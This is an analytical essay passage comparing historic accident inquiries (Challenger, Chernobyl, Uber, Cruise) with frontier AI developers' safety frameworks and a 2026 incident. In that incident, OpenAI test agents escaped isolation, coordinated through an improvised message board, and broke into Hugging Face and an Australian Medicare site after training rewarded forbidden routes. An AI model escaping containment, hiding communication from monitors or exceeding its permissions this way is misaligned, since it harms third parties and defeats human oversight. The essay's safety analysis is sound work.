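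Miller left for another job that month, and the car that killed Herzberg still had only one operator. The news site The Information published his email in December 2018. Later that month Uber resumed testing with two people in each car, as he had asked. The NTSB's analysis of Uber's safety culture does not mention the email.

Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with Uber's records. Damage every other day would mean about 14 cases in February. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents during automatic driving over about 18 months, or roughly two a month, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. Miller may have counted minor damage and manual driving, or Uber's records may have been incomplete.

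His advice about the second operator is easier to defend, and he gave it in writing before anyone died. Roger Boisjoly's memo about the O-rings was similarly specific, but his superiors at Thiokol had six months to act on it. Uber's executives had five days, which was too little time to rebuild a test programme but enough to pause it, as Uber did the day after the crash.

### What Uber changed

When Uber resumed testing, it used only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and drove no faster than 25 mph. It reprogrammed the software to retain an object's earlier positions, allow for jaywalkers and brake without the one-second delay. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before impact.

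The company also installed cameras that sounded a chime when the operator looked away, and it let any employee ask for testing to stop on safety grounds. It set up a safety department independent of the development and testing teams, as the Rogers Commission had also wanted at NASA. Uber expected to need until about 2024 to put a full safety management system in place. In December 2020 it agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another self-driving developer, so it never completed the plan itself. Uber has since offered rides in other companies' driverless cars instead of developing its own.

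### The Cruise crash and who knew about the dragging

In San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an unoccupied Cruise self-driving taxi. The taxi struck her at 18.6 mph and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and a twentieth of a second later the taxi began pulling over with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

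Cruise said the taxi had "unavoidably struck her". Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, drew a different conclusion from the engineering study attached to the law firm's report. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) notes that the taxi had sped up while the woman was on the crosswalk in front of it. It could have stopped in time if it had braked the moment she entered its lane. Some delay is probably inevitable, but the dragging is harder to excuse, because the taxi could have stayed where it was until remote staff had checked the scene.

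Cruise had received other warnings, including dozens of complaints from city emergency crews that robotaxis were blocking roads and disrupting their work. In August 2023 a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine that had its lights and siren on, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted the size of the fleet. Koopman regarded the earlier incidents as ample evidence that Cruise had removed its human safety drivers too soon. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) also suggests that criticism over blocked traffic may have led Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly. If so, a remedy for one problem worsened another, as when NASA's stronger leak checks made the O-rings in the nozzle joints more likely to burn.

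Cruise learned of the dragging gradually. According to the law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, one contractor monitoring the taxis remotely from Arizona saw the taxi pulling over, and another saw and heard it hit the woman. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. Yet Cruise first classified the crash as minor. At 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash, an engineer who had checked the data from Arizona told an internal channel with 77 members that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath.

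The law firm found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee had known this on the night of the crash. Koopman points out that "employee" leaves out the contractors. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits these six hours fairly well, because the people with the best information worked for other firms, some in another state, but it does not fit what Cruise did the next day.

### What Cruise told regulators and the public

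More than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. The leaders were preoccupied with news reports that blamed the taxi for the first collision. They decided not to correct Cruise's public statement, and press staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting the woman.

Cruise planned to show officials the full video and answer their questions. In notes from a meeting to prepare for the briefing with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, a company lawyer is recorded as calling the dragging the "Biggest issue candidly". But nobody raised it at the briefing. Connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly at three meetings that day, including those with NHTSA and the DMV. Cruise sent NHTSA the video within hours and discussed the dragging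 openly with the city's police, fire and transport departments, but left it out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. The DMV, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

The law firm blamed "poor leadership", bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise had meant to mislead them. That conclusion needs caution, since the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview any regulators. The Justice Department also investigated (Fortune, 2024), and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Luu, a technology blogger who summarised the law firm's report, thought Cruise had probably been more open than most big technology companies would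 have been. If so, other companies are likely to repeat its mistakes.

Cruise's staff expected the video to "speak for itself". Allan McDonald had likewise relied on one word on a chart to inform NASA headquarters about the effect of cold. In both cases, people gave officials the material but left them to identify the danger themselves. Koopman does not compare Cruise with the organisations investigated in 1986.

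Cruise left out information after an accident, whereas Thiokol and Marshall did so before one, when the information might have prevented it. Cruise's omission is closer to the Soviet delegation's account of Chernobyl in August 1986, which stressed the operators' mistakes and did not mention the control rods. Cruise stressed the Nissan driver's fault and left out what its own car did next. The omission came to light within days, when Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, told a Forbes reporter that he understood the woman had been dragged.

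### Keeping the taxis on the road

On 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the cars' overall record did not justify grounding them. Vogt called the crash an "edge case".

Cruise's record was one injured pedestrian in just over five million miles. If the risk per mile is constant, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from one injury per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million. The record was therefore weak evidence of safety, like the shuttle's 24 successful flights. It was also irrelevant, since Cruise now knew of a specific fault that every car in the fleet might share. Mulloy had reasoned similarly in 1985, when he waived the launch constraint for successive flights.

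Some Cruise staff called the sequence of collisions an "insane hypothetical", much as the RBMK's designers had insisted that the conditions for a positive scram would never arise. Koopman could not tell whether Cruise had knowingly accepted the danger or had never considered it. The law firm did not examine how Cruise managed safety, so there is much less evidence about the risks Cruise accepted than about those accepted at NASA, or even at Uber.

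Cruise stopped its driverless service and recalled 950 vehicles. Vogt resigned, other staff who had dealt with regulators left, and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce. Welch (2024) reported in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that GM blamed poor leadership. Koopman observed that Cruise's public response emphasised its relations with regulators, and hoped that Cruise was also fixing the technical and operational faults. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis and redirected the work to driver assistance for private cars.

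## The argument that AI companies are normalising danger, 2024 to 2026

The people who investigated the Uber and Cruise crashes could read internal messages and question staff. Barkett and colleagues had no such access when they argued, in September 2026, that frontier developers are drifting towards disaster much as NASA did. They worked from published policies, research papers and news reports, and they call their contribution "conceptual rather than empirical". Their argument has four steps:

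1. Four conditions preceded the *Challenger* accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They were production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.
2. Frontier developers now show all four conditions at once.
3. The conditions work through approved procedures, so a company can complete every safety process it has and still drift towards failure.
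4. Existing safety teams, evaluations and safety frameworks may therefore offer less protection than they appear to.

The idea that drift works through approved procedures comes from Vaughan, who found that NASA had followed its own rules. It also makes the argument hard to refute, because a company may be drifting even when it completes its safety checks. Barkett and colleagues chose their three accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that such cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in disaster. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that all four conditions exist at today's developers, which can be compared with what the companies and their staff have published.

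### Production pressure

AI companies face financial and competitive pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Anthropic had filed in June for a stock-market listing that could value it at almost $2 trillion. OpenAI was preparing a listing at more than $1 trillion. Both companies also want to stay ahead of Chinese developers, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

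Barkett and colleagues make the stronger claim that the burden of proof has moved to those who urge caution "in a manner structurally identical to what occurred at NASA". They offer little evidence for this. Three of the four works they cite predate ChatGPT: a book from 2014, a theoretical model of an AI race from 2016 and a conference paper from 2018. Such works can explain why competition might shift the burden of proof, but they cannot show that it did so in any particular decision. In the *Challenger* case, by contrast, Robert Lund testified under oath that Thiokol's managers tried to prove the motor would fail.

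Recent decisions provide evidence both for and against this argument. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported a computing overhead of about 20 per cent for the company's new monitoring. In November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model so that researchers could build better protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay in January (CyberScoop, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors apparently did not regard the delay as a serious loss. However, OpenAI told reporters that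 on 28 August, ten days after announcing its pause, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

The delays are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. NASA also stopped flying for dangers that everyone recognised, such as faulty wiring, but not for ambiguous ones. OpenAI paused after its agents had broken into another company, an unambiguous danger. The pauses show that developers do not put the schedule ahead of every danger, but Vaughan never claimed that NASA did. They provide little evidence of how developers treat an odd test result that might mean nothing.

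### False assurance from past success

Barkett and colleagues argue that developers treat good evaluation results and uneventful releases as proof of safety, and that each release makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. That inference would be as poor as it was for the shuttle, whose 24 successful flights were weak evidence of safety because a dangerous vehicle could easily have completed them too.

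OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* supports this premise only in part. OpenAI wrote that it had felt confident in its earlier releases because the models were too limited to cause severe harm, and that it expected this reassurance to end soon. The framework also treats each test result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. However, it relies on precedent for some new models. A model that OpenAI derives from one it has already judged to be below the "High" threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to suspect a large gain in ability. This rule is a sensible way to save effort, but NASA's reviews worked the same way, with each accepted flight becoming the starting point for the next.

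Anthropic's experience with biological risk complicates the premise further. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests could not establish that the risk was high either, and by the time a long laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. NASA's managers faced similar uncertainty about how the O-rings would perform in the cold, and they launched. Anthropic says that in such cases it applied the stricter safeguards. If so, it rightly placed the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. However, its later revisions show that the same uncertainty also became one of its reasons for abandoning fixed thresholds.

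### What departing staff have said

Structural secrecy is harder to check from outside, and Barkett and colleagues rely largely on resignations. They name three former OpenAI employees who left in 2024:

- **Jan Leike**, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.
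- **Daniel Kokotajlo** resigned in April after "losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly". He had expected OpenAI to invest much more in safety research as its models improved, and said this never happened.
- **William Saunders** testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. He said OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour, and that for long periods hundreds of its engineers could have bypassed its security and stolen its most advanced models.

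According to Barkett and colleagues, several former staff described standards eroding as releases went by without visible harm. The main complaints of Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders do not fit that description well. Leike objected to the company's priorities. Kokotajlo said that safety work had not kept up with the danger, which could be just as harmful but can happen without anyone relaxing a standard. Saunders came closest, since he described a known weakness that the company tolerated for a long time.

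The resignations do not show that warnings failed to reach the people in charge, since Leike was himself an executive. Kokotajlo's departure did reveal secrecy, but it was deliberate, so Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" does not cover it. OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and he refused, expecting to lose his shares in the company. OpenAI dropped such terms after they became public.

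In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

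People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff, but two senior employees still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of the account, which was not obviously in their interest. According to Nolan, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

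This testimony is good evidence of production pressure, but it counts against a simple comparison with *Challenger*. NASA's managers went ahead because they believed the risk was tiny. If Marks is right, senior people at AI companies think the danger is grave but continue because they expect others to continue anyway. That is closer to a deliberate gamble, though not necessarily a selfish one, than to the normalisation of deviance.

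Barkett and colleagues could reply that people may fear AI in general and still grow used to particular faults. This is plausible. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development, so general alarm can coexist with rapid work. Showing that staff had grown used to particular faults would require records of how they handled specific warnings, which resignation letters rarely contain.

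Staff also need information to notice what their managers have missed. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share the complete version of its risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July guarantees the complete reports to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to other staff with regular clearance. The company cited sensitive information and its own growth as reasons. Two hundred readers are still far more than the handful of NASA officials who knew about the O-ring launch constraint, but Anthropic's decision restricts what the other staff can check.

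### Independent oversight

Barkett and colleagues make a stronger case when they argue that developers write their own safety policies, test their own models and decide whether the models have passed. OpenAI's framework provides for outside evaluation when the company decides that a release warrants it and a suitable evaluator is available. Anthropic requires external review of its risk reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish their criticisms. But Anthropic selects them, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

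It is less clear that this oversight is eroding. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the American aviation regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the aircraft, and had come to rely on trust built over decades of mostly successful cooperation. AI regulators have no such history. Barkett and colleagues describe AI governance as "embryonic", so it has had little chance to erode. If anything, the formal rules have grown. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to request an external review.

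Their better argument is that people learn to evaluate frontier models largely by building them, so expertise accumulates inside the companies. Even if outsiders gained legal powers, they could still fall further behind in the expertise needed to use them.

### How the safety frameworks changed

Safety frameworks are the best public evidence on drift, because developers date each version and usually describe what they changed. The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its original commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The company separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

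The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of all its competitors, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also promises a delay if all its main competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Otherwise, it "would strongly consider" a pause. The November delay shows that Anthropic can hold a model back under the new policy, but in most cases it is no longer obliged to.

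Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first establish that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Two companies bound by this rule could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, since each would have to stay more protective than the other. But a third company without such a rule could lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

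Other changes attracted less attention, and some look more like the gradual adjustments that Vaughan described. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced staff to test often instead of thoroughly. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before it built models that needed them.

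In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop outsiders from stealing a model. The standard had previously excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that few employees could steal a model and that the main dangers did not depend on such theft. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to its models that same month. The reasoning may be sound, but a company has the strongest motive to relax a standard just before it must meet it.

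The changes did not all go in one direction.

| Date | Developer | Loosened | Tightened | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full assessments every six months, not three | Must make a positive case that a model is well below the danger thresholds | Experience with testing |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | No longer defines the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
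| April 2025 | OpenAI | May lower safeguards if a rival's are weaker; stops tracking persuasion | Tracks AI self-improvement as a separate danger | A possible release by a rival; persuasion did not meet its criteria |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security | None | Reassessment of the threat |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Removes the promise to pause | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Unclear tests, politics, and measures too hard to take alone |
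| April 2026 | Anthropic | None | Trust can request an external review | None |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Fewer staff are sure to see complete risk reports | Must disclose when it redacts the public version | Confidentiality and company growth |

Some revisions are hard to classify as stricter or looser. In February 2026 Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons covered models that could significantly help a capable team cause damage far beyond COVID-19. By July it covered damage comparable to COVID-19, which is stricter. But the model now had to substitute for one of the world's few leading specialists, which probably requires more ability. Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice between February and July, and admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

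Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, but was still rewriting it in August 2026, when tests suggested that a model called Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* and set out stronger safeguards. It had begun training Astra's more powerful successor four days earlier. This illustrates the problem with self-regulation, since OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were adequate. It does not prove that OpenAI broke its rule, which lets development continue once the safeguards are specified.

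### Learning or normalisation?

Barkett and colleagues admit several limits to their case. They have no "smoking gun", because the full record of an organisation's drift usually becomes available only after a disaster. The resignations and policy changes they cite would also fit organisations that are learning honestly under difficult conditions. The comparison with hardware is imperfect, since an engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring but may not be able to tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a fault. They also acknowledge that AI companies are much more alert to risk than NASA was, with large safety teams and a public literature on what could go wrong, and that for some of these companies talking about safety is part of their commercial identity.

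They propose a test to distinguish learning from normalisation, but have not carried it out. If developers are learning, their revisions should follow new information about safety, whereas if they are normalising danger, the revisions should follow competitors' moves and become more permissive over time. The revisions above allow a rough attempt at this test.

OpenAI's changes in the summer of 2026 look like learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes them to the Hugging Face breach and the early results on Astra. Most of Anthropic's smaller changes also came with a technical or practical explanation, convincing or not.

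Anthropic's removal of the promise to pause fits the prediction about competition better. The company gave three official reasons: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest measures were very hard for one company to take alone. It emphasised rivals more in statements to the press. Firstpost reported that it cited "heightened competition", and Semafor reported that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic also wrote that it was not yet in the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals overtook it. It therefore changed its policy in response to a forecast about competitors, a case the test does not clearly cover.

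A deeper flaw in the test is that NASA would have passed it. The agency accepted more O-ring erosion after new tests and calculations, not because another country had launched a rocket, so the proposed criterion would count its decisions as learning.

It may be more useful to ask whether a standard loosens or tightens as evidence of danger grows. NASA responded to worse damage by loosening its limit, while OpenAI responded to Astra's results by tightening its controls. Anthropic's record is less reassuring. After its models had, in its words, "clearly approached" some of the thresholds, it removed its promise to pause. It also narrowed its security standard in the month the standard first applied. Both changes loosened a safeguard, as NASA did, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic did apply the ASL-3 safeguards.

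Anthropic announced and defended its February policy rewrite in public, whereas Vaughan described NASA changing in small steps. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. The blogger thezvi, a severe critic, thought the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* still preferred an open admission to a quiet breach later. One can reject Anthropic's reasoning about competitors without claiming that it failed to notice what it was doing.

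On this evidence, Barkett and colleagues have shown that production pressure is intense and outside oversight is weak, but not that danger has become normal to the people making decisions. Some of the best testimony suggests that it has not. The minor revisions may be more informative than the famous one, because few people outside the companies were paying attention to them.

### Another use of the term in AI

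The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already applied Vaughan's term to AI in a December 2025 blog post, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, but to a different problem. He wrote about organisations that come to trust the output of language models, even though it is unreliable and attackers can manipulate it. A company might let an AI agent act on emails without human approval, suffer no harm for several months and conclude that this is secure, when perhaps nobody has tried to attack it.

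Rehberger's usage is closer to Vaughan's than Barkett and colleagues' is in one respect, because it concerns people who, since nothing has gone wrong so far, accept a component that does not perform as safe use requires. But it applies to anyone who uses AI, including a bank or a hospital, and the remedy may be as simple as restoring a human check. Evidence that customers trust chatbots too much would not show that frontier developers have relaxed their standards for dangerous models, or vice versa.

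## The warnings OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The Hugging Face breach made public some evidence of how OpenAI handled particular warnings, which resignation letters rarely record. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, where they took control of some servers and copied private code and data. No one was killed or injured, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The breach did far less harm than the *Challenger* and Chernobyl disasters. It is compared with them because people at OpenAI had noticed trouble several times beforehand and the tests had continued.

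OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to measure how well its models could break into software. It had switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the hacking. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What followed |
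|---|---|---|
| Months before the breach | Two employees thought the newest models were poorly monitored during tests | Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | An alert led on-call staff to an ExploitGym run | They advised that nobody needed to stop it |
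| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over a shared software service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Responders had fixed the weaknesses they knew about | The hacking tests resumed |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face | The breach ran its course |
| 19 July | An alert revealed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and traced the breach the next day |

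### The employees' emails

The New York Times reported the employees' warning on 29 September, in an article that Business Standard also ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees had emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that the tests needed to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

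The people in charge at OpenAI apparently gave the schedule as their reason, which is more direct evidence of production pressure than the 1986 inquiries found for the O-rings. Those inquiries had to infer that the schedule influenced the decision to launch. The emails at OpenAI also reached people with the power to act, whereas Boisjoly's memo stayed inside Thiokol. The House committee concluded that the *Challenger* decisions were made poorly by people who had been told enough, and that conclusion therefore fits this episode better than the Rogers Commission's.

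This evidence calls for caution. The employees spoke anonymously, and they warned about monitoring in general rather than predicting a break-out. The executives' concern about release dates is also hard to connect to the model that did most of the hacking, since OpenAI never planned to release it. The emails may have been about other tests.

The newspaper described the exchange as part of a pattern. Independent researchers said they had found flaws that exposed employees' internal messages and customers' conversations with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company took every concern seriously and acted at once on flaws that outsiders reported, according to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. A pattern would matter because the best check on hindsight is how an organisation treats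 comparable warnings. But the newspaper may have heard mostly from researchers with complaints, since those who got a quick and polite answer have less reason to talk to a reporter.

### The tests that nobody was watching

The employees were right about the gap in monitoring. OpenAI already had programs that read the reasoning a model writes as it works and flag signs of misconduct. They covered many of its large training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

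OpenAI was watching least closely where it had deliberately removed other safeguards. Chernobyl's operators similarly had the least information about their reactor at low power, when it was most dangerous. They could not have added instruments that night, whereas OpenAI only had to decide to extend its monitors, and has since done so.

OpenAI estimated that the monitors it was using in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, because its researchers had already used their knowledge of the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The estimate therefore has a similar problem to the judgments of Fischhoff's volunteers, who could not set aside an outcome they had learned. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI had already received one in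 June.

### What staff saw in May and June

In May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service. By 26 May, some had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both around that time, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the messages or understand their importance. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing why.

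Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits this case well. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have hidden the observation, yet it did not pass from one part of the company to another in almost six weeks. After the 1983 warning about the RBMK's control rods, word of a proposed limit at least reached the plants, whereas OpenAI's warning seems never to have reached the responsible leaders.

The May observation was probably the most valuable of the warnings, because OpenAI was still training new research models, including the one that later led the breach. OpenAI afterwards found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, had risen sharply during a training run that contributed to that model. Training had also rewarded some agents for completing tasks by forbidden routes. If OpenAI had acted in May, it might have stopped reinforcing this behaviour, rather than only trying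 to contain the result in July. Leon Ray's 1977 objection to the booster joint also came early, when a redesign would have been cheapest because the shuttle had not yet flown.

On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research network. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software service as a message board and a way to move through the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's account gives no reason for this advice, but a test of hacking ability is meant to produce activity that looks like hacking, so staff may have had trouble telling a dangerous run from a successful one. Chernobyl's operators had similarly assumed that alarms after emergency shutdowns were false.

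NASA's engineers accepted erosion after running tests and calculations and defending the result at several levels of review. For its decision, OpenAI describes only advice from the staff on duty. OpenAI had much less time, which makes the mistake easier to forgive, but the decision received less scrutiny. It also had a safer alternative than anyone at Chernobyl, where an emergency shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor. Because stopping a software test loses only time and computing power, a reasonable doubt should be enough to stop one, and anyone who wants to continue should have to show that it is safe.

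### The repair of 5 July

Late on 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out the shared software service. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the service offline, removed the access the agents had used, rebuilt the service and told its manufacturer about the flaw. The rebuild also happened to erase the agents' messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found other ways to reach the internet and communicate.

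OpenAI emphasises that the leaders of this response did not know what the internal team had seen in May. Its own chronology suggests a more embarrassing lapse, because on-call staff had traced the June alert to the same message board only eight days before the July incident. Two groups therefore knew about the board, and one of them handled security alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* likewise lists the June alert and the May observation as separate missed warnings.

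The repair resembles Mulloy's reliance on a stronger leak check in 1985. In both cases, people fixed a fault and treated the fix as a reason to proceed, without explaining why it had appeared. OpenAI's responders closed one route out of the test environment but did not ask why so many agents were looking for one.

The agents tried alternatives until one worked, whereas hot gas does not search for another path when engineers improve a seal. A successful repair is therefore weaker evidence of safety for AI agents than it was for a rocket joint, and NASA relied too much on such evidence even for the joint.

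The failed repair also shows that some of the missed opportunities might have achieved little on their own. If on-call staff had stopped the run on 27 June, they would probably have prevented the breach only if OpenAI had then kept the tests closed until it understood what the agents were doing. OpenAI did interrupt the tests eight days later, and the agents got out again within about a day of the restart. Similarly, postponing *Challenger* to a warmer day would probably have prevented a disaster only if NASA had kept the shuttles grounded until it understood the problem.

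### An accident that OpenAI did not notice

Everyone watching knew within seconds that *Challenger* was lost, but OpenAI did not discover the breach of Hugging Face until a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data had been affected. By the time OpenAI realised that it was responsible, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

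The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face. The agents had turned back to those systems, and a security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies compared their evidence. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

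OpenAI therefore discovered the breach partly by luck. If the agents had done nothing after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of it from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already come across the address of OpenAI's software service.

### The late notice to Australia

Another breach had already gone unnoticed. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was about three weeks after the internal team's observation and eight days before the June alert. The agent retrieved non-public information, but the government said no personal data was involved. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and was more concerned that nobody had asked the agent to break in.

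OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of past training and evaluation runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 26 August the company published its long account of the Hugging Face breach. It did not notify Australia of the Medicare breach until 10 September, 83 days after it happened and at least 29 days after OpenAI's own staff had documented it.

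OpenAI emailed the notice to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived, so Australia caused some of the delay. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public on 24 September after telephoning Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), he complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the form of the notice was also unacceptable. He announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had not detected the agent themselves.

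There is no good evidence that OpenAI meant to conceal the breach. Its email described what the agent had done and offered a briefing. Cruise disclosed less in its first reports to federal regulators about the dragged pedestrian. But OpenAI sent the email to a public inbox, and the recipient had to work out how serious the matter was, as readers of McDonald's chart about cold rubber had to do.

When OpenAI's staff assessed the June alert, nobody at the company knew about the Australian case, in which an agent had broken into a government website the week before. NASA's engineers had seen the burned seals and misjudged the danger, whereas OpenAI had not looked at the evidence in its own records. Uber had similarly filmed its test drivers without checking the recordings.

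### Competing explanations

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, took the employees' emails as proof of greed. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) predicted that the emails would become the main exhibit in any lawsuit and compared the case with the Ford Pinto. This is close to the amoral calculator explanation. The executives' reply suggests that they put the schedule ahead of better monitoring, but it does not show that they expected a breach and judged it acceptable, the kind of calculation that made the Pinto case notorious. The breach later delayed OpenAI's research by weeks, so even a purely selfish company would have improved its monitoring if it had foreseen this.

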